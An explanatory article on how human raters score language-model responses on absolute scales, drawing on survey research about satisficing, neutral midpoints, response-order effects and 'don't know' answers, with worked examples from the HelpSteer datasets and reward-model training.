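# Neutral midpoints, "don't know" options and satisficing in absolute rating tasks

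## How people give absolute ratings, and what the ratings are used for

An absolute rating is a score that a person gives to one item on a scale, without choosing between that item and another. Companies that develop language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people called raters to score the models' responses this way. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether cooked rice is still safe after five days in the fridge. The chatbot's three-paragraph reply warns about a bacterium that survives boiling, gives a limit in days, and explains how to cool rice quickly. A rater reads the question and the reply, then scores the reply from 1 to 5 on five qualities. She might give it 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 5 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 4 for verbosity.

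Someone reading the scores later can't tell why the rater gave an answer a 3. She may have found it half right, she may have had no idea how long rice keeps, or she may have been on her eightieth answer of the day and picked 3 because it looked safe. Survey researchers have worried about the same ambiguity for decades, because questionnaires also ask people to place one thing at a time on a scale, and some people settle for a good-enough answer to save effort, which is called satisficing.

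The five attributes in the example come from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), for which about 200 raters scored 37,120 responses for the chip maker NVIDIA. Helpfulness is the overall usefulness of the response, correctness covers both errors and omissions, and coherence means that the text is clear and does not contradict itself. Complexity is how advanced the language is, and verbosity is how wordy the response is given what the user asked. Each attribute is scored from 0 to 4, so a 2 corresponds to a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

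A response can rate high on one attribute and low on another. In one practice example for the raters, a user wants a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response merely copies the passage's first sentence. It gets 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence on the 0-to-4 scale.

### The four steps of answering

*Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) describes four steps in answering a survey question carefully. The respondent interprets the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a single judgment, and translates that judgment into one of the options offered. The rater with the rice answer has to do all four steps five times.

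**Interpretation.** The rater first has to decide what "helpful" means here. The user asked something close to a yes-or-no question, so she must judge whether the paragraph on cooling rice is helpful or just padding. Krosnick notes that people usually settle on one reading of a question and revise it only if it leads to something implausible, so two raters can interpret "helpful" differently without either noticing. This happened in *HelpSteer2*, a successor dataset with at least three raters per response. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) found low agreement at first. They and their contractor then had to settle whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation, and how to score helpfulness when the user's instructions are unclear.

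In the retrieval step, a respondent in an opinion survey searches her memory. The rater has the answer on her screen, so she partly rereads it and partly recalls or looks up facts about rice. The text is enough for rating coherence, but rating correctness also takes knowledge of how long rice keeps. If she has no idea, this step yields nothing to base a correctness score on, even though the form still requires a number. The HelpSteer2 form lets a rater mark herself "Not confident/Unsure" about correctness, but she still has to give a score.

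At the judgment stage, the rater decides how much weight to give each thing she has found, such as a sound warning, a limit she only half trusts and a paragraph nobody asked for. Across the responses in HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness scores correlate at 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that factual accuracy determines how helpful a response is once nearly all responses are coherent. Raters who let one score influence the other would also produce a high correlation, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which explanation is right.

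**Mapping** is the step in which a rater converts her judgment into a point on the scale. If she concludes that an answer is decent but padded, she could enter either 3 or 4 on a form that shows only numbers. HelpSteer describes the middle point as "partially helpful but misses the overall goal" and the next point up as "mostly helpful", with room for improvement. With those descriptions in view, she would probably enter 4. Krosnick reports that ratings are more consistent and more accurate when every point on a scale is labelled in words.

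### What the centre of a scale means

The meaning of a rating scale's centre depends on its two ends. In *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, DeCastellarnau (2017) defines a bipolar scale as one that runs between two opposite poles, such as "dissatisfied" and "satisfied", with a neutral midpoint. A unipolar scale runs from zero to the maximum of one quality, for instance from "not important at all" to "important", and has no neutral midpoint.

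The midpoint of a five-point scale can mean neutral if the scale runs from "very bad" to "very good", but it means moderately helpful, which is mild praise, if the scale runs from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". An answer that neither helped nor harmed the user belongs at 3 on the first scale and at 1 on the second.

*Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment* reviewed questionnaires on whether people's basic psychological needs are met. About half of those measuring need satisfaction and support used unipolar scales, and half used bipolar ones. Someone who doesn't agree with a statement could express that by choosing "neither agree nor disagree", at the centre of a bipolar scale, or "do not agree", at the bottom of a unipolar one. The same view could therefore produce a middle score on one questionnaire and the lowest score on another.

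Krosnick cites work in which respondents took a scale numbered 0 to 10 as unipolar and one numbered −5 to +5 as bipolar, and their answers shifted accordingly. DeCastellarnau found one study with somewhat higher reliability for unipolar scales, but thought that was too little evidence to settle which kind gives better data.

The form in HelpSteer mixes meanings within a single page. Its wording, shortened, is this:

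| Attribute | Lowest point | Centre | Highest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | not useful or helpful at all | partially helpful | extremely helpful |
| Correctness | completely incorrect | a mix of correct and incorrect | completely correct |
| Coherence | completely incoherent | a little unclear | perfectly coherent |
| Complexity | basic | intermediate | expert |
| Verbosity | succinct | average length | verbose |

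Only the midpoint of the verbosity scale is close to neutral, meaning neither wordy nor terse. The midpoint for coherence is worded as a criticism, and it is far from typical, since the average coherence score in HelpSteer2 is 3.64 out of 4. For complexity and verbosity, a higher score isn't necessarily better. In the blue-light example, the two good summaries both get full marks for helpfulness and the middle score for verbosity.

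### Reliability, validity and the split-ballot experiment

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement: whether the same response would get about the same score from another rater, or from the same rater on another day. Agreement between raters is the usual evidence. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

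where $O_{ij}$ is the share of responses to which one rater gave $i$ and another gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share that chance alone would produce given how often each rater uses each score. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the gap is squared, a disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one.

Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after the team improved the process, and kappa for coherence rose from 0.169 to 0.387. Clearer guidelines probably explain some of the increase. But the team also used up to five raters per response and kept the three who agreed most, and it removed raters who often disagreed with others. Both steps raise kappa even if nobody rates better. Kappa for coherence is also lower when nearly every response is coherent, because there is little real variation for raters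 to agree about.

Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. High reliability doesn't establish validity. If raters all gave long answers high marks for helpfulness, they would agree with one another but would be measuring length. (HelpSteer2 shows little sign of this, since the correlation between length and helpfulness is only 0.08.) Low reliability does limit validity, because a score that is mostly noise can't track anything closely.

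A split-ballot experiment is the standard way to find out how a question's wording or format affects the answers. Researchers divide the respondents at random and give each group a different version. If half the raters score the rice answer on a form with a centre point and half on a form without one, any difference beyond chance variation must come from the form. But researchers can't tell from the difference alone which group is closer to the truth. For that, they need an outside standard, or at least a measure of reliability within each group.

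### What developers do with the scores

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. In a later stage, called post-training, developers shape the model to answer questions well, and they use absolute ratings at several points.

One use of the ratings is to train a reward model, which learns from human judgments to predict how good a response is. Wang and colleagues took a language model, added a layer that outputs five numbers, one per attribute, and trained it on HelpSteer2 to minimize the squared difference between those numbers and the raters' scores. If the recorded helpfulness of the rice answer is 3 and the model predicts 4.5, the squared error is 1.5² = 2.25, and training lowers the prediction.

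The main alternative is to train on choices between two responses, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. Only the difference between them appears. Add 10 to the reward of every response to the rice question and nothing in the formula changes, so a reward model trained this way has no fixed level from one prompt to the next. Absolute ratings supply one.

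NVIDIA's recent models combine both kinds of judgment. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons in writing about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. The developers trained it by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding its better outputs, with the reward

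$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |P_{h1}-G_{h1}| - |P_{h2}-G_{h2}| - |P_r-G_r|$$

Here $P$ is a prediction and $G$ is the value in the training data; $h1$ and $h2$ are the two helpfulness scores, $r$ is the ranking, and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the data hold helpfulness scores of 3 and 4 and a ranking of 4, and the model predicts 4, 4 and 3, it loses one point on the first score and one on the ranking, so $R = -2$. The formula does not account for whether the 3 in the data came from a careful rater.

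The reward model then trains the chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot writes 16 responses, and the reward model compares each with its two neighbours in a ring, because comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons instead of 16. A response's basic reward is the average of its helpfulness scores from its two comparisons, with the ranking as a tiebreaker and some adjustments for length. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of reward model but compares all the pairs. In both cases, part of the training data comes from the HelpSteer3 project. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes that project's human annotations.

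These scores are absolute in form, but the model is shown a second response when it gives them. The raters for HelpSteer2 also scored two responses to the same prompt one after the other, a method Wang and colleagues adopted because it gave better calibrated scores. In the original HelpSteer, raters scored each response independently of the others.

Developers also use scores to filter training data, keeping only the best responses from a large pool. This filtering suffers when the reward model is trained on choices, which don't record how good each response is. Suppose the pool holds two responses to the rice question that deserve 5 and 4, and two responses to a tax question that deserve 2 and 1. A reward model that only learned which response is better within each pair might score both pairs 1 and 0. Keeping the top half would then select the responses that deserve 5 and 2, whereas absolute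 scores would select the ones that deserve 5 and 4.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how much this matters. They trained three matched versions of a reward model on HelpSteer ratings, one with each prompt's true average rating, one with the averages shuffled among prompts, and one with no averages. They then used each version to pick the top 30 percent of responses to 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the true-average version's picks had human helpfulness ratings 0.118 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale than the no-average version's picks, and 0.111 points higher than the shuffled version's. This gain was modest but appeared with every random seed. The no-average version was slightly better at ordering responses to the same prompt, with 76.1 percent of pairs correct against 75.3 percent for the true-average version. In a preliminary test of whether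 the gain leads to a better chatbot, they trained on data filtered with and without the prompt-level part of the scores and detected no difference.

The last use of absolute ratings is evaluation. The instructions in HelpSteer tell raters that their scores help the team understand how changes affect a model's performance, and the simplest way to measure this is to compare average scores. An average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not match the wording of the scale. Krosnick reports that ratings are most valid when the labels divide the scale into steps that people perceive as roughly equal. Average coherence rose from 3.30 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, and Wang and colleagues plausibly credit the stronger models that wrote the newer responses. But Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that the two datasets also differ in their raters and rating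 procedure, and nobody can separate those effects after the fact.

Some developers tell raters how to use the scale. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of small language models, includes guidelines for raters to consider each response on its own merits, use the full scale, and avoid clustering their ratings around the middle. This could discourage raters from entering 3 out of habit, but it could also push a rater who finds the rice answer moderately helpful to enter a 2 or a 4.

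## Satisficing: why people settle for a good-enough answer

A rater who enters a 3 out of habit has stopped looking for the right score once she has a passable one. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, described this way of choosing in the 1950s and called it satisficing, as opposed to optimizing. Someone looking for a flat could visit every flat in the city to find the best, but most people take one that seems good enough and stop looking.

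Survey researchers borrowed the idea in the 1980s. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, pointed out that interviews demand a lot of mental work for little reward. A respondent may have to count last year's visits to the doctor, give opinions on one political controversy after another, and rate the ups and downs of her life as a single point on a scale. She may have agreed to the interview out of curiosity or a wish to help, but Krosnick and Alwin suspected that such motives often fade early and that people then settle for merely satisfactory answers.

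Krosnick published the full theory in 1991. It builds on the four steps of careful answering (interpretation, retrieval, judgment and mapping). *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) had used a similar four-stage process to explain how people answer questions about their attitudes.

### Weak and strong satisficing

In weak satisficing, the respondent carries out all four steps but does each less carefully. Krosnick describes someone who thinks less about what the question means, searches her memory less thoroughly, combines what she finds carelessly and picks an option imprecisely. The rater with the rice answer would be satisficing weakly if she skimmed the reply, compared its limit in days with the first thing she remembered about leftovers, and entered a 4 because "mostly helpful" sounded about right.

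In strong satisficing, the respondent skips retrieval and judgment. She reads the question superficially and picks an answer that will look reasonable, without consulting what she knows or believes. The question's wording may suggest such an answer, and if it doesn't, she picks one arbitrarily. For example, a rater might glance at three tidy paragraphs and enter a 3. Krosnick puts optimizing at one end of a continuum and strong satisficing at the other, with many degrees of carelessness in between.

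Krosnick's 1991 paper linked satisficing to a handful of response strategies. Roberts and colleagues, in *Satisficing in Surveys* (2019), a systematic review of research on the theory, sort them this way:

| Strategy | Form | What the respondent does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | weak | stops comparing options once one seems acceptable |
| Acquiescence | weak | agrees with a statement whatever it claims |
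| Endorsing the status quo | strong | prefers to "keep things the same" when asked about a change of policy |
| Straight-lining | strong | gives every item in a set the same point on the scale |
| Answering "don't know" | strong | declines to give an opinion |
| Mental coin-flipping | strong | picks an option at random |

The middle of a rating scale is missing from this list, although Krosnick later named the neutral point as another "safe" answer.

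Giving one of these answers doesn't necessarily mean that someone satisficed. Someone who says "don't know" after searching her memory thoroughly has optimized, and so has someone who weighs a policy and decides it should be kept. The theory is about how people arrive at an answer, but researchers normally see only the answer.

### The three causes

Krosnick expects respondents to satisfice more when the task is harder, when they are less able, and when they are less motivated. Difficulty depends on how hard it is to understand the question and recall the relevant information, on distractions, and on how fast an interviewer reads. Ability covers general skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic, and already having an opinion on it. Motivation depends on how much respondents enjoy thinking, how important the topic is to them, whether they believe the survey will be useful,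 how the interviewer behaves, and how tired they are.

Roberts and colleagues give Krosnick's expression for how the causes combine:

$$p(\text{satisficing}) = \frac{a_1(\text{task difficulty})}{a_2(\text{ability}) \times a_3(\text{motivation})}$$

The causes of satisficing combine by multiplication. If the three $a$ terms, which look like weights, are all 1, then raising the difficulty from 1 to 2 raises the ratio from 0.25 to 0.5 for a respondent with ability 2 and motivation 2. If her motivation is only 1, the same change raises it from 0.5 to 1. A hard question should therefore increase satisficing more among tired or less able people than among alert, skilled people.

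The expression can't literally be a probability, because the ratio can exceed 1. If the $a$ terms are weights, they collapse into a single constant, $a_1/(a_2a_3)$, so fitting the expression to data couldn't show that ability matters more than motivation. It works better as a statement of whether each cause makes satisficing more or less likely, together with the claim that the causes amplify one another.

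The theory then rests on three premises:

1. Answering carefully takes effort.
2. The effort people make depends on difficulty, ability and motivation.
3. Low effort leaves patterns that researchers can recognise in the answers.

### Does effort vary as the theory predicts?

The claim that careful answering takes effort rests mainly on an analysis of the steps involved. In Krosnick's account, even interpreting a question means taking in the words, grouping them into concepts, settling on a meaning for each concept, and working out how the concepts fit together. This is plausible, but Krosnick and Alwin conceded that the amount of mental work a question demands of each respondent is very hard to measure.

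Researchers can still check whether answers get cruder when the task gets harder. In *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017) studied the round numbers people often give when surveys ask about amounts of money. They found more rounding on harder questions and among respondents with low ability or low motivation, and less when people consulted their records, which makes the task easier. This fits the theory, but people who consult their records are probably more motivated to begin with, and a round number can be an honest report of an approximate memory.

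The evidence on motivation is less consistent. Krosnick and Alwin used the 1980 General Social Survey, which interviewed 1,468 American adults. About a third of them rated how important it is for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10 percent of this group gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9 percent did so for all but one or two. More educated people varied their ratings more (education correlated 0.25 with the variance of a person's ratings). Krosnick and Alwin also expected parents to vary their ratings more than people without children, because the topic matters more to parents, but they found no such difference.

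Krosnick reports a similarly disappointing result from a 1988 study of response-order effects, which are changes in answers caused by changing the order of the options. The effects were no stronger among people who were less certain of their opinions or thought the topic less important. Caring about a subject may not make people answer questions about it more carefully. The theory could still be right, since importance is only one of several sources of motivation, but it is the one a researcher would think of first.

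### Response-order effects

A respondent who weighs every option should give the same answer whichever option comes first. If answers change with the order in a split-ballot experiment, some people must be choosing partly for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Response-order effects are therefore better evidence of satisficing than most other response patterns, because those could also come from sincere answers.

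Krosnick argues that the direction of the effect depends on whether people read the options or hear them. People reading a list start at the top. They tend to look for reasons in favour of whatever they are considering, and the options are usually all plausible, so they soon find a reason to accept an early one. This produces a primacy effect, an advantage for options near the beginning. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts the listener's thinking about the one before. The last option gets the most thought and is the freshest in memory, which produces a recency effect, an advantage for options near the end.

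Earlier studies had seemed to contradict one another, with some finding primacy effects, some recency effects and some no effect. Sorting them by whether respondents read or heard the options explained most of the disagreement. In Krosnick's review, whenever written options produced an effect on questions without a scale, it was a primacy effect, while nearly all the effects with spoken options were recency effects.

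Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, assembled 548 experiments from 149 telephone surveys that the polling company Gallup ran between 1995 and 2000. Each question offered two options that do not lie on a scale, such as describing Bill Clinton as trustworthy or dangerous. Gallup read the options in one order to about half the respondents, chosen at random, and in reverse order to the others. The experiments had 853 respondents on average.

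An option gained an average of 2.19 percentage points when it came last instead of first. A statistically significant recency effect appeared in 19.2 percent of the experiments, and a significant primacy effect in only 1.8 percent, no more than chance would produce. Most experiments showed neither, so if this is satisficing, it changes the results of a typical two-option question only a little.

The effects varied with education and the difficulty of the question. Holbrook and colleagues scored difficulty from 0 to 1, based on the number of sentences, words per sentence and letters per word.

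| Education | Average recency effect (percentage points) | Predicted increase from difficulty 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 2.89 | 28.05 |
| High school, or technical training after it | 2.62 | 21.34 |
| At least some college | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The figures in the last column look very large because a question scores 1 only if it is the most extreme of all 548 on every measure of difficulty. A rise of 0.1 is more realistic and goes with an extra 2 to 3 points for people without college education and almost nothing for the rest. This is the multiplication in Krosnick's formula, with hard questions increasing response-order effects more among people of lower measured ability. Holbrook and colleagues say nobody had shown this interaction for response-order effects before.

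Effects were also larger for questions later in the interview, by about 0.03 points for each earlier question, or 1.5 points per 50 questions. Fatigue could explain this, but position made no detectable difference among the 285 experiments with no more than 20 earlier questions. Gallup randomised the order of the options but not the difficulty or position of the questions, so these comparisons involve different questions on different topics.

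Age made no difference either, which is a problem for the theory because working memory declines in old age. The average effect was 2.07 points for people aged 65 and over and 2.21 for younger people. An earlier study had found larger effects among older respondents. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that this result may have been due to education rather than age, since older Americans in the 1970s had less schooling on average than younger ones.

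Absolute ratings need separate evidence, because their options form a scale. Krosnick suggests that people's opinions often cover a range of acceptable points, and that a satisficer takes the first point within her range, whether she reads the scale or hears it. If the rice answer seems worth either a 3 or a 4, a satisficer reading from 1 upwards would enter 3, and one reading from 5 downwards would enter 4. Studies of rating scales have found almost only primacy effects.

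But the causes of those effects are less clear. One study of rating scales found a larger primacy effect among people with weaker cognitive skills, as the theory predicts, but no larger effect when interviewers read faster. Another found that the effects were no larger late in the questionnaire. Krosnick concludes that the factors that strengthen order effects may be different for rating scales than for other questions.

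### How much does satisficing harm the data?

Vriesema and Gehlbach (2021), in *Assessing Survey Satisficing*, measured satisficing among 409,721 pupils in California, nearly all in grades 3 to 12. The pupils answered 25 questions, each with five response options, on four scales of social and emotional skills: self-regulation, confidence in their own abilities, awareness of others, and the belief that intelligence can grow. The researchers tried their analysis on the previous year's data, then publicly registered their hypotheses before testing them.

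They counted a pupil as satisficing if she stopped before the end, skipped at least one question along the way, or gave the same answer to ten or more questions in a row (straight-lining). This applied to 30.36 percent of pupils. Skipping was the most common form, at 24.99 percent of all pupils, while 5.38 percent straight-lined and 3.73 percent stopped early (some did more than one). When pupils straight-lined, they chose the far-right option 46 percent of the time and the middle option 30 percent of the time.

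Vriesema and Gehlbach recalculated the results without the straight-liners. The average for confidence fell from 3.53 to 3.49 on the five-point scale, and the other three averages moved by 0.01 or 0.02. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent the answers are across the questions within a scale, changed by at most 0.02. The gaps between boys and girls stayed about the same.

The averages change so little because there are few straight-liners, so the small changes don't show that the straight-liners' own answers were nearly right. If removing about 5 percent of pupils lowers an average by 0.03 or 0.04, those pupils must have averaged more than half a point above the rest. Straight-lining is probably tolerable for a school that wants to know how its pupils are doing on average, but not for a teacher who looks at one pupil's scores.

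The 30 percent count is also hard to interpret. Pupils who skipped questions skipped 1.77 on average, and a child may skip a question because she doesn't understand it or doesn't want to answer it. The count would also have missed a pupil who chose the first acceptable option on every question. The study therefore measured the damage from only the most visible kind of satisficing, and less visible kinds could have added to it.

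Earlier studies found larger effects. Vriesema and Gehlbach cite one in which 61 percent of college students satisficed on one survey and 81 percent on another, and in which satisficing inflated the correlations between scales. In Krosnick and Alwin's full sample, valuing self-direction in children had a correlation of only −0.12 with valuing conformity. As they removed more of the people who gave most of the 13 child qualities the same rating, the correlation reached −0.47, closer to what studies had found by making people rank the qualities.

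Some of that shift would have happened even if nobody had satisficed. If people rated two qualities at random and we kept only those whose two ratings were far apart, the remaining ratings would be negatively correlated, because a high rating on one quality would have to go with a low rating on the other. Removing people because their ratings are too similar has the same effect. The California result is less exposed to this problem because Vriesema and Gehlbach removed only people with long runs of identical answers across several topics.

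### Objections to the theory

Roberts and colleagues complain that researchers usually infer satisficing from the patterns it is supposed to explain. A researcher sees many "don't know" answers, concludes that people were satisficing, and then uses satisficing to explain those answers. Very few studies measure satisficing directly, for example by asking people how hard they tried. When researchers don't find the expected pattern, they tend to conclude that nobody in that survey was satisficing instead of doubting the theory, so no result can count against it.

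This criticism is right about much of the literature, but it doesn't apply to every test. The theory also predicts where order effects will be largest, so Holbrook and colleagues could have contradicted it by finding equally large effects on easy and hard questions. Trap questions are another way to avoid the problem. They tell the respondent to give a particular answer, so anyone who gives a different one probably wasn't reading. Roberts and colleagues report that removing people who fail them can make results more reliable. But trap questions detect only gross inattention, because a respondent can read every word and still choose the first option that seems acceptable.

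The absence of a pattern is also hard to interpret. In the Gallup surveys, order effects were smaller when a question seemed complete before people heard the options, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" People may have thought harder about such questions, but Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have satisficed just as much. Some would have started forming an answer before hearing the options, so taking a shortcut no longer led them to favour the last one.

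Education is a crude measure of ability. Of the 64 articles in Roberts and colleagues' review that examined ability, 36 used the respondent's highest level of education and only 5 used a test of cognitive skills. Holbrook and colleagues defend using education by arguing that it correlates strongly with such tests. In the General Social Survey, education has a correlation of 0.47 with vocabulary test scores, compared with −0.05 for age. Education is therefore a better measure than age, but it shares only about 22 percent of its variation with the vocabulary scores.

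Satisficing may include people who need different remedies, a deeper problem that a better test of ability wouldn't solve. A respondent who listens carefully to a long question but can't remember the first option while she hears the second will favour the last option, just like someone who isn't trying. Both might count as satisficing under Krosnick's theory, since low ability makes careful answering harder. Paying respondents more or reminding them to concentrate might help those who aren't trying, but those who already are need a shorter question.

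It isn't clear how deliberate satisficing is, either. Krosnick writes as though people decide to compromise their standards. Roberts and colleagues point to research on judgment in which shortcuts are largely automatic, and note that researchers who study satisficing rarely say whether they mean deliberate or automatic shortcuts. If the shortcuts are automatic, a respondent may believe she did her best, and asking her how hard she tried won't reveal much.

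Finally, people can sincerely give the same answer to several questions in a row. A mother who rates honesty, responsibility and good manners as extremely important may mean all three. Bais, Schouten and Toepoel (2022), in *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?*, make the same point about someone who chooses the first option for five questions in a row. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing questions that it would make no sense to answer identically. In the California survey, any run of ten questions covered several topics, and agreement was a good sign on some questions and a bad sign on others, so few pupils could have sincerely given the same answer throughout.

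Researchers can check for acquiescence in a similar way. Krosnick cites more than 40 studies in which people responded to pairs of contradictory statements, such as enjoying and not enjoying socializing. Their answers should have been strongly negatively correlated, but the average correlation was only −0.22. Many people must have agreed with both statements or disagreed with both, so at least some of their answers can't have reflected a considered opinion. Random carelessness would also weaken the correlation, but ten of the studies showed a tilt towards agreement in particular. On average, 52 percent of people agreed with a statement, while only 42 percent disagreed with its opposite.

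### Results across many studies

Roberts and colleagues searched for articles published between 1987 and 2015 that used the idea of satisficing to compare the quality of survey answers. They found 141, of which 92 reported survey experiments. Among the studies that examined each cause, 58 of 78 found a significant effect of task difficulty, 39 of 57 found one of motivation, and 39 of 64 found one of ability. These counts include effects in the wrong direction. For each response pattern, the reviewers also counted the articles with at least one effect that fitted the theory and the articles with at least one that contradicted it:

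| Pattern | Articles | Effect fits the theory | Effect contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" and no-opinion answers | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Middle answers on rating scales | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Straight-lining | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Acquiescence | 24 | 8 | 6 |

The theory predicts response order effects and "don't know" answers well. For straight-lining and acquiescence, nearly as many articles contradict it as support it. Roberts and colleagues suspect that other causes contribute, such as cultural differences in how readily people agree, and that researchers measure the same pattern in too many different ways. Findings on middle answers rarely contradicted the theory, but at least 14 of the 25 articles found no significant effect on them.

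The true record is probably somewhat worse than these counts, because journals are less likely to publish studies with null results. The reviewers also had trouble deciding what some studies were testing. Two of them independently judged whether each article examined motivation and agreed only two-thirds of the time (kappa = 0.35), though they later settled their disagreements. Some of the studies were not designed to test the theory.

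There was even less support for the idea that the causes multiply. Of the 64 articles that examined more than one cause, 32 reported a significant interaction. Roberts and colleagues see this as a possible problem for the theory, but it may be a smaller problem than it looks, because whether causes seem to multiply depends on the method of analysis. If 5 percent of people straight-line, and a hard task and low motivation each double the rate, then 10 percent will straight-line with either cause and 20 percent with both. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale each doubling adds nearly the same amount. A researcher using it would find almost no interaction, even though the causes multiply as Krosnick proposed.

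A later test is harder to reconcile with the theory. Bais and colleagues followed members of one Dutch panel through ten surveys on different subjects in 2012 and 2013, looking at eight kinds of suspect answer, including "don't know", neutral answers, agreement and straight-lining. They reasoned that if low ability causes such answers, the same groups should consistently give more of them. Instead, people of a given age or education level gave more suspect answers than other people in some surveys and fewer in others. Under Krosnick's formula, the effect of ability can shrink when a survey is easy, but it can't change direction. Some of the reversals may come from sincere answers, because people of different ages and education levels hold different opinions on different subjects. Bais and colleagues conclude that suspect answers may depend more on the survey and its questions than on respondents'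 cognitive ability.

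## What a middle answer can mean

Bais and colleagues counted neutral answers among their suspect ones, but someone who chooses the middle of a scale may have thought carefully and ended up there. Suppose a rater scores the rice answer from 1, "very bad", to 5, "very good", on a form with no words on the points in between. At least six states of mind could lead her to enter a 3:

| State | What the rater is thinking |
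|---|---|
| Neutral position | I've checked all of it, and it's neither good nor bad. |
| Ambivalence | The warning about the bacterium is excellent, but the limit in days is dangerously long. |
| Indifference | I could judge this, but I don't care how good an answer about leftovers is. |
| A slight lean | It's probably a bit better than middling, but I'd have to reread it to be sure. |
| No opinion | I have no idea how long rice keeps. |
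| Uncertainty about the scale | It's decent but padded, and I can't tell whether that makes it a 3 or a 4 here. |

Of these positions, only the neutral one matches what a 3 means on this scale. The ambivalent rater has a detailed opinion, but her 3 for a reply with one excellent part and one dangerous part looks the same as a 3 for a reply that is bland throughout. The rater with a slight lean is satisficing in Krosnick's sense, because with a little more effort she would have chosen a 4. More effort wouldn't help the rater with no opinion unless she looked up the facts. The rater who is unsure about the scale has already judged the reply but doesn't know which number matches her judgment, so clearer labels would help her.

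The states overlap in practice. People rarely form opinions on things they don't care about, so indifference and having no opinion often go together. Researchers also define the states differently. *Mismatching middle options* (Höhne and Krebs, 2020) uses "indifference" for both a neutral position and no position at all.

Personality researchers have the same problem when people describe themselves. *If Gordon Allport was right* points out that a "neutral" response to a statement can mean "it depends", "I have no idea" or "I do not understand the statement". A researcher who adds up the scores treats all three as a middling amount of the trait.

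### Asking people why they chose the middle

The most direct way to tell these states apart is to ask. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, did this with 3,113 people in Britain, whom the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed face to face in April and May 2008. Each person got one of three questions at random:

- how satisfied or dissatisfied they were with the performance of the European Commission
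- how important or unimportant it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology
- whether they agreed that the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweigh any dangers

Sturgis and colleagues picked topics that most people don't think about much, so that many respondents would have no opinion. Interviewers showed a card with five options, with "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" or its equivalent in the middle. "Don't know" wasn't on the card, but interviewers recorded it if someone said it, and they weren't told to press for another answer.

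Anyone who chose the middle then got a follow-up question about why. They could say that they didn't really have an opinion on the issue, that they had an opinion "right in the middle", or that neither description fitted. Those who chose the last option explained their answer in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

| | European Commission | Nanotechnology | GM foods |
|---|---|---|---|
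| Respondents | 1,029 | 1,031 | 1,053 |
| Volunteered "don't know" | 28.6% | 30.3% | 18.2% |
| Chose "neither/nor" | 30.3% | 12.1% | 27.4% |
| *Reason given by those who chose "neither/nor"* | | | |
| No opinion | 65% | 66% | 53% |
| Opinion right in the middle | 16% | 13% | 25% |
| Neither description fits | 18% | 22% | 21% |
| *After coders sorted the explanations* | | | |
| No opinion | 79% | 84% | 69% |
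| Neutral opinion | 18% | 13% | 26% |
| Unclear | 3% | 3% | 5% |

Between 69 and 84 percent of the middle answers came from people with no opinion. Sturgis and colleagues call such an answer a "hidden don't know".

Moving the hidden don't knows out of the middle cuts the share of all respondents with a neutral opinion of the European Commission from 30 percent to about 5 percent, and raises the share with no opinion from 29 percent to just over half. If we score the answers from 1 for "very dissatisfied" to 5 for "very satisfied", the average falls from 2.63 to 2.45, because the hidden don't knows had been counted as 3s.

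Hidden don't knows can also change conclusions about who holds which opinion. In a statistical model of the original answers, men were significantly more satisfied with the Commission than women. Without the hidden don't knows, the estimated gap shrank by about 40 percent and was no longer statistically significant, partly because fewer people remained in the analysis. Sturgis and colleagues also concede that they had no outside standard to test which version of the data is more valid.

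The coding of the explanations was rough in places. Of the 312 people who chose the middle on the Commission, 57 said neither description fitted. Coders put three people who said the Commission's work didn't affect them under "no opinion", although this sounds more like indifference. They put three others under "neutral" for saying the Commission doesn't have Britain's interests at heart, which is plainly a criticism. These cases are too few to change the overall result.

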